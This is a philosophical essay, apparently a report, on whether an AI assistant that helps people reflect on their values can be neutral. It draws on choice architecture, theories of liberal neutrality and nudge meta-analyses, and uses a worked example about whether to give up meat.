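# Can an AI that helps people reflect on their values be neutral? The argument from choice architecture

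## What a reflection assistant decides, and what neutral could mean

A reflection assistant is an AI system that helps a person work out what they value or what they ought to do. General-purpose chatbots already do this when someone asks whether to report a colleague or how much to give to charity. Philosophers have also proposed more specialised versions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that asks a person about their moral principles, gathers the relevant facts, and ranks the available options by how well they fit those principles. One example is helping a diner who cares about animal welfare choose a restaurant. Some writers on AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) imagine a superintelligent adviser that would help people settle moral questions that have been open for centuries.

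Many people would want such an assistant to be neutral, meaning that it helps users think but leaves the conclusion to them. Work in behavioural economics gives a reason to doubt that it can be.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained that reason in 2008 with an invented example. Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools, finds that she can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent by rearranging the dishes, without changing the menu. Thaler and Sunstein call the way options and information are arranged for a chooser *choice architecture*. A *nudge* is any feature of the arrangement that predictably changes what people choose without removing options or much changing their incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. A *default* is what the chooser gets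 by doing nothing. If every tray came with carrots unless the child asked for fries, carrots would be the default. Real defaults can have effects at least as large as Carolyn's 25 percent. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that about twice as many people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out as when they had to opt in.

Because conversations often change beliefs, this report also uses the term *steering*. It means predictably moving a person towards some conclusions rather than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Some critics would reserve the word for influence that somebody at least foresees, as Carolyn does once she has her results. The wider definition used here leaves open whether steering is wrong.

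### Five decisions

Any assistant that talks through a moral question with someone arranges considerations the way Carolyn arranges dishes. It decides which questions to raise, which facts to mention, what order and wording to use, and when to stop.

Giubilini and Savulescu's design shows why a developer cannot avoid these decisions. They start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and holds them all in mind at once. Unlike this judge, software that gives practical advice has to select, and Giubilini and Savulescu accept that it needs some criterion of relevance, which they take from the user's own values. The software first has to find out those values by asking questions and, in their words, "offering me a range of possible ethical criteria among which to choose". Somebody has to draw up that range, and a user who sees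 animal welfare and fair trade on the list may not think of religious dietary rules, or may take their absence as a hint that they matter less.

An assistant cannot avoid these decisions by holding back. If it replies only "What do you think?", it has still asked one question, mentioned no facts and stopped immediately. Even if it shuffles its questions at random, each user gets them in a particular order.

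A friend who gives advice makes the same five decisions, and nobody worries much about it, but an AI system makes them for far more people. Suppose a certain opening question changes the conclusion of one person in fifty. Nobody would notice this in a friend's ten conversations, but across ten million users it would change the conclusions of 200,000 people, all in the same direction if the question always favors the same side. Human advisers have leanings too, but their leanings differ, and a woman who distrusts her priest's advice can ask her sister. If most people took their moral questions to a handful of assistants, the advisers' leanings would cancel out less than they do now. Mistakes would also be harder to spot, because fewer people would have reached another answer by another route.

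### Ana's question

Ana asks an assistant whether she is obliged to stop eating meat. She eats it most days. She hates the thought of animals suffering, and every Sunday she cooks a meat stew with her grandmother, but she has never thought about the two together. Below are two conversations she might have. In both, Ana starts with the same convictions and the assistant tells her only true things.

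| Decision | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Is it wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor benefit? What does meat give you that other food could not? | What place does meat have in your life? How much can a duty ask of a person? Is it wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor benefit? |
| Facts | Farmers keep most chickens raised for meat in large indoor sheds and slaughter them at a few weeks old. Healthy adults can eat well without meat. | Farms differ a great deal in how they treat animals. Nobody can say for sure how much one shopper changes the number of animals that farmers raise. |
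| Order | Animals first, then Ana's life | Ana's life first, then animals |
| Wording | "animals killed for food" | "meat from farms with low welfare standards" |
| Stopping | When Ana says that she probably ought to give up meat | When Ana says that she will buy less meat, from better farms |

In the first conversation, Ana agrees straight away that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor benefit. Then she learns about the sheds. When the assistant asks what meat gives her, she thinks of the stew, but compared with the sheds it seems like a matter of taste, and she says she probably ought to stop eating meat.

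In the second version, she begins with the stew and describes it as what keeps her close to her grandmother before the assistant gets to animals. She answers the question about suffering as she did before, but she no longer counts her own benefit as minor. The principle therefore does not seem to settle her case, and she decides to eat less meat, from better farms.

One more question might have changed the outcome of either conversation. In the first, asking whether the killing bothers Ana or only how the animals lived might have led her to the better farms. In the second, asking whether a family custom would excuse cruelty to a dog might have led her to give up meat. The example only requires that such shifts be possible, and how easily real people make them is an empirical question.

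### Three senses of neutral

Whether either conversation was neutral depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have spent decades distinguishing the word's meanings, mostly for a state whose citizens hold different "conceptions of the good", or views about what makes a life worth living. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten sorts these meanings with a simple schema in which a state adopts a policy with certain intentions and the policy has certain expected effects. One can ask for neutrality in the intentions, in the effects or in the policy itself. The schema applies fairly well to an assistant if we replace the policy with the conversation and the conceptions of the good with the views Ana might come to hold.

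*Neutrality of aim* means not acting in order to favour any moral or political view. John Rawls, probably the most influential liberal philosopher of the last century, claimed this for his own theory of justice, and he did not claim neutrality of effect. Both of Ana's conversations could satisfy it, and nobody could tell from the transcripts. If a developer chose the first opening because test users found it clearer, the aim was neutral. If an animal charity wrote the same words to win converts, it was not. (For a trained system, "aim" has to mean either the purpose for which developers shaped its behaviour or the goals that the system itself pursues, if it has any.)

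Patten thinks this test is too permissive. Legislators might establish the majority's church only because they expect this to increase citizens' respect for the state, with no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. The policy would pass the test because the legislators neither aim to promote the religion nor rely on a judgment of its worth, yet most people would say it takes a side. A company could treat Ana similarly by dropping the question about animal suffering because users who hear it tend to close the app, without caring whether anyone eats meat.

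*Neutrality of effect* instead means leaving every view as likely to win the person over as it would have been at some *baseline*, the situation treated as zero influence. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, takes two versions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The weaker one covers only people's chances of living by the ideal they already hold. The stronger one also covers how likely they are to adopt one ideal rather than another. The stronger version is the one that matters for an assistant, since Ana arrives without a settled view.

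Some made-up numbers show what the baseline does. Say that Ana has a 0.7 probability of concluding that she must give up meat after the first conversation and a 0.3 probability after the second. Whatever the baseline is, it supplies a single number, so at most one of the two conversations can match it. Which one depends on what somebody picks:

- If the baseline is the answer Ana would have given on the spot, the number might be 0.3, and the second conversation comes out neutral.
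- If it is the answer she would have reached after an evening of thinking alone, it might be 0.5, and neither does.
- If it is the answer she would have reached after talking to a vegetarian friend, it might be 0.7, and the first one does.

As Iwasa reports it, Raz argues that there are always rival baselines with conflicting verdicts and no rational grounds for preferring one of them. He discusses Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay trades with neither but could supply something useful that only one side lacks. If the baseline is no trade, sending nothing is neutral, but if failing to help counts as hindering, sending nothing hurts the side with the shortage. Wojciech Sadurski answered that the two armies have rational expectations about who will supply them, and that these fix the baseline. Iwasa replies that expectations vary with what each party assumes.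 Ana's case adds a further difficulty, because what she can reasonably expect from an assistant depends on what assistants usually do, so the baseline would shift with the practice we are using it to judge. Carolyn has a similar problem if she tries to get the children to pick whatever they would have picked "on their own", because her experiment has just shown that what they pick depends on where she puts the food.

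Few people defend this sense of neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention it to set it aside. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), which applies the debate to AI, quotes Rawls as calling it "undoubtedly impossible". Patten objects that almost every policy fails to be neutral in this sense, including ones that no liberal would give up. For instance, boring and unpopular ways of life have a harder time surviving where the law protects the basic liberties than under a regime that locks people into them.

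*Neutrality of treatment*, Patten's own proposal, means giving each view the same kind of help or hindrance, whatever the effect. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money treats them equally, though one would usually need more than the other to be as successful. Likewise, a town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if it has too few cricketers for a game.

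Neither of Ana's conversations passes this test. In the first, the assistant makes her defend eating meat but not the principle about suffering. In the second, it tests how demanding a duty can be but not her attachment to the stew. A third conversation could do better if the assistant put the strongest case for each view in equally plain words, raised an objection to each, and asked Ana to answer both. She might still end up on the same side nine times out of ten, but on Patten's account that would not count against the conversation.

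Two difficulties remain. First, Patten grants that the idea needs a measure of help that does not turn back into a measure of results. This is easy for money, but it is much less clear whether one question about the sheds helps one view as much as one question about the stew helps the other. An assistant could ask the same number of questions for each view, but some questions are much stronger than others, and the obvious way to judge their strength is to look at how far they move people, which measures results again. Second, equal help can seem unfair. Iwasa repeats an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Similarly, an assistant that helps both views equally may leave Ana with whichever one she found easier to put into words when she arrived.

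An assistant's neutrality also depends on whether one looks at a single conversation or at all of them together. An assistant that gave half its users the first conversation and half the second would treat the two views equally across its users but unequally in every conversation.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether neutrality is incoherent for a reflection assistant or only hard to reach. A developer who promises a neutral conversation is confused if nobody can describe one without contradiction. But if the problem is only that nobody yet knows how to build one, developers can at least get closer. Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, while Dai and Xiao quote him as saying that it "can be a matter of degree". The second question is whose values decide what neutrality leaves open. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether Ana hears about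 the sheds before she talks about her grandmother. If neutrality doesn't settle that, the decision could rest on the developer's moral views, the majority's, Ana's own, or whatever keeps her using the app.

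## The argument that every adviser steers

Ana's two conversations end differently because of decisions that no assistant can avoid making. Her case generalises into an argument that no reflection assistant can be neutral:

1. An adviser has to make the five decisions about questions, facts, order, wording and stopping.
2. Some of these decisions predictably change what people conclude.
3. No way of making them has zero influence, so none of them can serve as the baseline.
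4. Whoever makes them therefore favours some values over others.
5. So no reflection assistant is neutral.

No single author puts the argument in quite this form, but each step has defenders. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that no design is neutral, because Carolyn has to put the food somewhere. Sunstein has since extended this claim well beyond cafeterias. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016), he points out that television stations need numbers, and that people are more likely to choose station 2 or 3 than station 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort. Similarly, much of contract law consists of rules for what happens when the parties haven't said otherwise, so even a government that wants to leave everyone alone ends up setting defaults. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), a piece for the law blog Verfassungsblog, he concludes that it is "pointless to object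 to choice architecture or nudging as such".

This is the *inevitability argument*: since every arrangement influences choosers, it is permissible to arrange choices with those effects in mind. Its conclusion is only about permission, and Sunstein stops short of step 5. He writes that choice architects "can at least aspire to important kinds of neutrality", such as neutrality among religions, between men and women, and across political views. One of his examples shows how he can hold both views. Suppose a country presumes that voters support the incumbent unless they say otherwise. Every election needs some rule about people who don't mark a ballot, but that doesn't justify this one, and ignoring blank ballots would treat the candidates more equally.

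Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw the stronger conclusion, at least about politics, though they also propose eight ways of approximating neutrality. Two of their reasons answer possible objections to step 3. They argue that an assistant that says nothing to avoid influencing people still favours whichever side is already stronger. If the assistant refuses to discuss meat, for example, Ana will probably go on eating it most days. They also argue that a moderate view is itself a position. A vegan and a cattle farmer could both reject a compromise such as "Eat less meat, from better farms".

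They also argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A neutral assistant would therefore side against anyone who rejects those values.

### A superintelligent adviser

Perhaps a capable enough adviser could avoid this problem by telling Ana everything relevant and leaving the rest to her. Lukas Gloor describes such an adviser in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in his series on moral anti-realism (roughly, the view that no moral truths hold independently of what anyone values). He imagines a lakeside mansion where somebody can spend as long as she likes working out what she values. A superintelligent AI that knows the various schools of philosophy answers her questions. It can also run simulations, for example to show her what she would have come to value if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. At the end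 she writes down her values precisely. These count as her "idealized values", the ones she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed.

The AI's designers have programmed it to give value-neutral advice. Gloor adds that they can succeed only up to a point, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the AI has to start with one.

Ana's case shows why an adviser's method matters. Suppose she recoils at the thought of refusing her grandmother's stew. One adviser might treat this reaction as evidence about what matters and look for principles that fit it. Another might treat it as a bias, because years of Sunday dinners would produce the same reaction whether or not eating meat were wrong. Both are respectable ways to do moral philosophy, but the first is more likely to favor eating the stew. An adviser could describe both methods and let Ana pick, but it would have to choose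 how to describe them, and she would need some method for picking.

Even after the designers settle the method, Gloor expects the AI's guidance and wording to have "free parameters", or choices the task leaves open. If two sentences are equally accurate and clear, the AI still has to say one of them first.

Gloor calls such things judgment calls and distinguishes them from pitfalls, which are bad but, at least in theory, avoidable. For example, the person in the mansion might lose centuries to pleasure simulations, or an attacker might tamper with her reflection. She might come across an argument that persuades her only because of a quirk in how human minds work. Gloor's example is a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values for more, and feel as though they have learned something about morality.

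Somebody has to make judgment calls about how a person reflects, and though these aren't mistakes, they affect what she concludes. She can reflect alone, which may make her lonely and bored, or with people she loves, whose values she may then come to share. If the outside world is paused while she thinks, nobody needs her help, and she may be less likely to build her life around relieving suffering than if she could see it. Gloor also counts the order in which she meets new considerations as a judgment call.

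The distinction matters because better engineering can remove pitfalls but not judgment calls. It isn't always clear which is which, though. Gloor lists the AI's wording among the judgment calls and "subtle pressures exerted by AI assistants" among the pitfalls, and the same sentence could be both. Presumably the pressure becomes a pitfall in the case he describes, where the AI wrongly thinks it knows the user's values better than she does. He claims only that complete value-neutrality "may be an illusory notion".

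His essay also bears on step 3. The conclusion Ana would reach after ideal reflection is an attractive baseline, provided that ideal reflection would lead her to a single conclusion. An assistant could then be neutral by leaving her no further from that conclusion than she was before. Gloor thinks slightly different versions of the process could leave the same person confident of very different values, in which case he calls her values "under-defined".

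He grants that this is a matter of degree and that much of what people learn along the way is real discovery, so the baseline might exist for some of Ana's questions and not for others. A moral realist, who thinks there is a fact about whether Ana may eat meat, would reject more of his view. But realism wouldn't help a developer much in practice, because nobody can measure how far a conversation pushes people away from the true answer without knowing what that answer is.

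### From effects to values

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. According to the earlier steps, every way of holding the conversation has effects, and according to step 4, each way favours some values. "Favours" is ambiguous. It might just mean that some values do better as a result. Step 4 then follows almost trivially, but the argument rules out only neutrality of effect, which few people ask for. Or it might mean that the conversation expresses somebody's values, as an animal charity's script would. This is a more serious charge, but it doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because effects can be accidental.

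Suppose a developer sorts the discussion topics alphabetically, so that in English Ana hears about animals before family, and this makes her more likely to give up meat. In German, *Familie* would come before *Tiere*, and the push might go the other way. The order has an effect in both languages, but the developer didn't choose it because of any view about meat. Similarly, Sunstein grants that some legal default rules come from "traditions, customs, spontaneous orders, and invisible hands", and says that they nudge people all the same. He is right, but it doesn't follow that anybody was trying to move people in that direction.

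A defender of step 4 could reply that alphabetical order stops being an innocent choice once the developer learns that it steers English speakers towards vegetarianism. She then has to keep it or change it, knowing its effect, though whether knowingly allowing an effect amounts to favouring it is a further question. This reply covers only effects that developers have discovered, so it doesn't show that every design expresses values from the start.

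Gloor's point about method supports step 4 better. A developer might choose alphabetical order without thinking, but an assistant that tells Ana her reaction to the stew is a bias relies on a view about what counts as a good reason. Any assistant that evaluates arguments needs a view of this kind. But such views are values about reasoning, and people who share them can still disagree about meat. Two vegetarians can also disagree about whether to trust their intuitions. So the argument can show at most that every assistant applies some standards of reasoning, and that those standards may help some moral views more than others.

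That is much more plausible than the original step 4, and it sounds less alarming. A mathematics teacher also applies standards of reasoning, and we don't call her biased towards the theorems that meet them. The comparison is limited, because mathematicians mostly agree about what counts as a proof, while moral philosophers still argue about whether intuitions are evidence.

### Incoherent or out of reach

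Fisher and colleagues call neutrality impossible in two senses. Some things are impossible because their description contradicts itself, like a round square. Others are impossible to achieve fully but can be approached, like a frictionless table, since engineers know what one would be like and can build tables that come closer to it.

Their technical reasons show only that neutrality can't be achieved. Training data carry human biases, and so do the human judgments developers use to shape a model's answers. They add that because language models generate text partly at random, a model that was neutral on average could still lean one way in a particular answer. This last point assumes that being neutral on average makes sense.

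Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality often can't be evaluated, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or be certain what an action will lead to. But an adviser may be neutral even if nobody can confirm it, just as a coin may be fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to be sure.

Their points about silence and the middle are more conceptual, but each depends on a particular sense of "neutral". Silence favours the stronger side in its effects, but it can still be neutral in aim, since a developer who keeps an assistant quiet about meat may have no wish to help the meat industry. The point about moderates applies only to an assistant that takes a position. A football referee doesn't become neutral by hoping for a draw, but an assistant that questions Ana about both sides and gives no verdict takes no position between the vegan and the farmer, although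 it may still push her towards one of them.

The point about tolerance is harder to answer. One reply is that an adviser can be neutral between the answers to a question without being neutral about everything, just as a judge can be impartial between two neighbours while being firmly against bribery. This reply works for Ana, since neither of her answers implies that she shouldn't examine the other. It doesn't work for a man who believes that doubting his pastor is a sin and asks an assistant whether to obey the pastor. If the assistant puts the best case for each side, it treats doubt as permissible, which he and his pastor deny. If it declines to, it sides with the pastor. For a question like his, even neutrality of treatment seems incoherent, and a better-built assistant would face the same problem.

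For most other questions, the case for incoherence depends on the missing baseline. Step 3 rules out talk of zero influence, but many comparisons still hold. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, yet we can still use it to measure correctly that today is five degrees warmer than yesterday. In the made-up numbers from earlier, the gap between Ana's two conversations is 0.4 whatever baseline we pick. If a developer could find a range of reasonable conversations whose results differed by only 0.02, it would hardly matter which of them Ana had, although they might all push her the same way compared with an evening on her own. How much the missing baseline matters therefore depends partly on how large the effects are.

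### How large the effects are

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and research on nudges supports it less than it once seemed to. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At *d* = 0.43, about 67 percent of the people who were nudged score above the average of those who weren't, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect.

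Studies that show an effect are easier to publish, which inflates the average effect across published studies. Mertens and colleagues detected this bias but didn't correct their headline figure for it, and two other teams then re-analysed their data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several statistical models of the bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections.

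More recent work combines the results of many meta-analyses. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudging, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pools 269 meta-analyses, covering incentives and "boosts", which try to improve people's decision-making skills, as well as nudges.

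| Analysis | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01, 0.07 or 0.08, depending on the method |
| Synthesis described by Conti and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first two rows use the same data and the others probably overlap with them, so the table shouldn't count as four independent results. The average in the third row depends heavily on the correction method. One method leaves it about the same and another removes it, and the synthesis warns that such corrections can go too far.

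A near-zero average effect doesn't by itself undermine step 2, because nudges that move people in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes this point about both re-analyses. It calculates that the models behind the near-zero averages also imply large differences between nudges, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the approach that Maier and colleagues used and 0.5 on one similar to Szaszi and colleagues'. If the effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, nudges move people by about 0.24 on average, in one direction or the other.

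Replication Index also questions the near-zero averages. The models assume that effects follow a bell curve, so they imply that researchers left many backfiring nudges unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot.

A nudge that makes people save less is useless to a policymaker who wants them to save more. But it counts as much in the argument about neutrality as a successful nudge, because it shifts their behavior just as far.

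The variation weakens the case for "predictably" in step 2. Szaszi and colleagues say that researchers have barely identified the conditions under which nudges work, so a developer who guesses which way an opening question will push people may well guess wrong. But Carolyn could test her arrangements instead of guessing. A company with millions of users can test opening questions in the same way, and can then predict their effects without knowing why they happen.

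Governments have already run many tests of this kind. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public agencies, so their sample wasn't limited to published trials. Across 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted, such as re-enrolling in a savings plan, by 1.4 percentage points from a base of 17.2 percent. In a comparison sample of published academic trials, the average increase was 8.7 points.

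A later paper by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024), reports suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the units underreported results in the unwanted direction, so even these records may be incomplete.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points means about one person in seventy acts differently, which is still a lot of people for an assistant with millions of users.

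Defaults seem to have larger effects. DellaVigna and Linos left the one trial that changed defaults out of their main analysis, and Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, found an average effect of 0.68, although several of the studies they reviewed found no significant effect and two found a negative one. The correction by Maier and colleagues makes this less certain. It lowers the average effect of nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.43. For nudges that provide information, the average falls from 0.25 to zero, with strong evidence that there is no effect on average.

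Mentioning one fact instead of another looks more like an information nudge, so an assistant's choice of facts may often matter less than step 2 implies. But a conversation can contain defaults too. If the assistant finishes with "So it sounds as if you think you should give up meat", Ana leaves with that conclusion unless she objects. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults are more effective when people see them as the designer's recommendation, and Ana could easily see the assistant's summary as a recommendation.

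Holding a moral conviction is still very different from being enrolled in a savings plan. These trials mostly measured what people did, and someone can stay enrolled in a plan without having an opinion about it. Conti and colleagues also cite research in which nudges worked better when they steered people toward something they already wanted. If moral conversations are similar, the assistant's closing summary would have little effect on a committed vegan and more on Ana, who arrived with reasons on both sides.

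## The reply that unintended influence is not steering

Suppose the assistant's closing summary tips Ana towards giving up meat. Some critics of nudging would ask whether anybody meant it to. They agree with Thaler and Sunstein that our surroundings always influence what we choose, but they object to one person directing another's choice, which they think is avoidable. They wouldn't call accidental influence steering. It does count as steering under the wider definition used so far, so their claim becomes that unintended steering doesn't make an adviser partisan. If they are right, an assistant could push every user the same way without meaning to and still be neutral in its aims, which is the neutrality that matters.

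### Influence with nobody behind it

Sunstein and Thaler (2003) wrote in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff answered that a government can decide that improving people's welfare is none of its business, in which case it isn't acting paternalistically, whatever effects its designs have. He called nudges manipulative partly because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices". Grill (2014) quotes this line in *Expanding the Nudge*.

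Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the objection in a 2010 essay that *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length. They worry about autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Suppose that television stations could get people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during popular programmes. This would remove no options, whereas fining drivers who don't wear seat belts does. Hausman and Welch still find the message more troubling in one way, because the driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has made up her own mind, unlike the person who brushes his teeth because of the message.

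They concede to Thaler and Sunstein that shaping choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable, and that deliberate shaping arguably leaves someone no less the author of her choice if the layout would have swayed her anyway. But they insist that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when an accidental layout would have distorted the choice just as much. Hausman (2018) says more bluntly in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, "Calculated nudging is not inevitable."

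Wilkinson, a political theorist, argues in a post for a London School of Economics blog that the same device can be manipulative when one person uses it and innocent when another does. A legislator who makes a pension scheme opt-out may be trying to get everyone to save. Another may pass the same law and be happy for people with good reasons to opt out. Wilkinson thinks that only the first is trying to control anyone, and that manipulation requires such an attempt.

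Hausman and Welch also discuss persuasion, which is closer to what an assistant does. They admit that an argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they say "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains" between exploiting someone's inattention and offering her facts and valid arguments. By this standard, an assistant that sways Ana with confident prose has done nothing objectionable, provided it was only trying to give her reasons.

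Grill agrees that designers can avoid intended nudging, but he doesn't think they gain anything morally by doing so. Someone designing a park could aim for the most beauty for the money and give no weight to the fact that a Zen garden encourages meditation and a big lawn encourages football. But if a designer chooses a warning sign for a power station because it is likelier to make people careful, she intends to influence them, and nobody would object. Grill concludes that leaving an artificial environment alone needs as much justification as changing it, at least when the change is free. He judges the influence by whether the designer's aim is among her legitimate concerns. Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) argues similarly that people who can't help contributing to others' choices may consider what they are contributing to.

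The warning sign is an easier case than Ana's, though. Everyone who walks up to a power station wants to avoid electrocution, while Ana is asking because she doesn't know what she wants. A software company also probably has no legitimate concern with whether she eats meat. So even if Grill is right that intending to influence people is harmless in itself, his test might rule out intending to influence her on this question.

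### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles (2025) give the most careful answer to the critics in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*. They begin by distinguishing four things that writers on nudging often confuse. They define nudging more narrowly than this report did earlier, because they require that a nudge help people by those people's own standards.

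| Term | What it means | Is it inevitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice environment | Any surroundings that affect what people choose, designed or not | Yes, and the critics agree |
| Choice architecture | Surroundings that somebody has modified, aware of the likely effect on behaviour | In some cases |
| Nudging | Choice architecture that is easy to resist and helps people get what they want | No |
| Paternalism | Interfering with people's choices for their own good | No |

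Carolyn could avoid paternalism by arranging the food for profit, or avoid nudging by moving the desserts to another building, since the arrangement would then no longer be easy to resist. The dispute is about the second row.

To settle it, Ivanković and Moles change the example so that Carolyn manages a single cafeteria. She can predict the effect of every layout open to her, including a random one and the one she'd get by doing nothing. A customer who has read about nudging accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to choose some layout and knew roughly what effect each would have, so he can't blame her for choosing with those effects in mind.

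Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and understands how one layout influences customers. If he tries that layout, the customer's complaint is fair, because Bill could have chosen not to use what he learned. His cafeteria would still have influenced people, but he wouldn't have known in which direction.

In the last case, protesters get Carolyn sacked, and the remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put the food back in almost the same places. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, takes over, sees what the layout will do, and is happy to leave it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer still has as much or as little reason to complain about him as about Carolyn.

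They explain this by distinguishing control over an environment from control over its effects. Anyone who runs a cafeteria controls the environment. Controlling its effects also takes knowledge, and someone who can reliably predict what every option will do, including doing nothing, already has that control. She can't give it up by leaving the layout alone. They argue that it makes little moral difference whether such a person changes the layout or keeps the one she found.

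The argument requires only modest knowledge. Carolyn has to know which dish a change will help most and which it will hurt most, and she may sometimes be wrong. In one example, she wants to sell a vegan dish to a crowd of meat eaters and puts it in the second most prominent spot, because diners would notice the push in the first and resist it. But her knowledge has to cover the alternative layouts too. Bridget, another manager in the examples, can predict the effects of some layouts but not others, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

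The argument also does not settle what Carolyn should promote. She could use it to defend a layout that sells salad or one that sells cake, and her customer could still object to the cake. Ivanković and Moles conclude only that the absence of a designer does not count in a layout's favor.

### Foreseeing an effect and wanting it

The comparison between Carolyn and James is a good argument that acting and refraining can be morally equivalent, but it is less convincing about intention. Ivanković and Moles first describe Carolyn's inaction by saying that she "chooses inaction for a particular effect to be produced", so she wants the effect whether she moves the food or not. James is happy with what he sees, but they acknowledge in a note that someone might question whether he intends it.

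A second James might leave the layout alone because moving counters is hard work. He knows how the layout affects sales, but he would leave it alone whatever the effect. The first James would move the trays if the salad stopped selling. Hausman and Welch could say that only the first James imposes his will on the customers.

Ivanković and Moles don't claim to have closed this gap. They say that being nearly certain of a side effect shrinks the difference between foreseeing and intending it, and they cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harms to be intended. They note that people usually don't judge foreseen benefits this way. This is a problem in Ana's case, because the question she came with is close to whether talking her out of meat would harm or benefit the world. A cattle farmer and a vegan could read the same transcript and disagree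 about whether the assistant steered her on purpose. Knobe's experiments also show only how people judge intentions, and those judgments could be wrong.

The argument does establish that the second James has to answer for the results. Ivanković and Moles give the example of a manager who displays iron-enriched food prominently, though the food could seriously harm the few customers with hemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the organs. If she knows this, liking how the display looked does not excuse her. Similarly, an assistant's developer can be neutral in aim and still owe users an explanation for a push she knew about and left in place.

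### Giving reasons and tossing coins

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell thinks people can escape the influence of their surroundings. He points to experiments on gain and loss framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether they hear, say, that 90 percent of patients survive an operation or that 10 percent die. As Ivanković and Moles report, he argues that asking people for their reasons can weaken this effect.

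Ivanković and Moles reply with the story of Jeff, a high-school senior. Posters warn him about the cafeteria's layout, and the staff ask him to think about why he wants what he wants. He does for a while, but then he gets busy with exams and his social life, stops noticing the posters, and the layout influences what he eats again. People have limited attention and can't reflect on every choice.

This is a good reply for cafeterias, but it is weaker for a reflection assistant, whose user has set time aside to think. A patient who stops to think can notice that the two descriptions of the operation are equivalent and correct for the wording, but Ana can't do the same because her two conversations contain different facts and questions. She could give excellent reasons at the end of either. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) raises the related worry that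 a designer may be able to rely on people's own reasoning to take them where the designer wants. Asking for reasons doesn't remove that possibility, and it matters which reasons the assistant asks for. In the first conversation, it asked Ana to defend only one side, so the request was itself part of the influence on her.

Hausman and Welch mention cooling-off periods as a way to counteract people's weaknesses without pushing them towards one option. An assistant could likewise tell Ana to sleep on it, which seems sensible. But if the sheds horrified her and the horror fades overnight, waiting makes her more likely to choose the stew.

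Randomising is the more radical way to avoid steering. If a coin decides between Ana's two conversations, nobody has chosen the one she gets. Ivanković and Moles quote Wilkinson as saying that with a random layout no person is "under anyone else's control".

Ivanković and Moles first object that it is often unclear what randomising would involve. A landscape architect can't design a park at random, and a doctor can hardly pick at random how to describe a diagnosis. Randomising is easier for an AI assistant, because software can shuffle a list of questions, as experimenters routinely do. But somebody has to write the list, and if it contains ten questions about animals and two about families, shuffling won't change those proportions.

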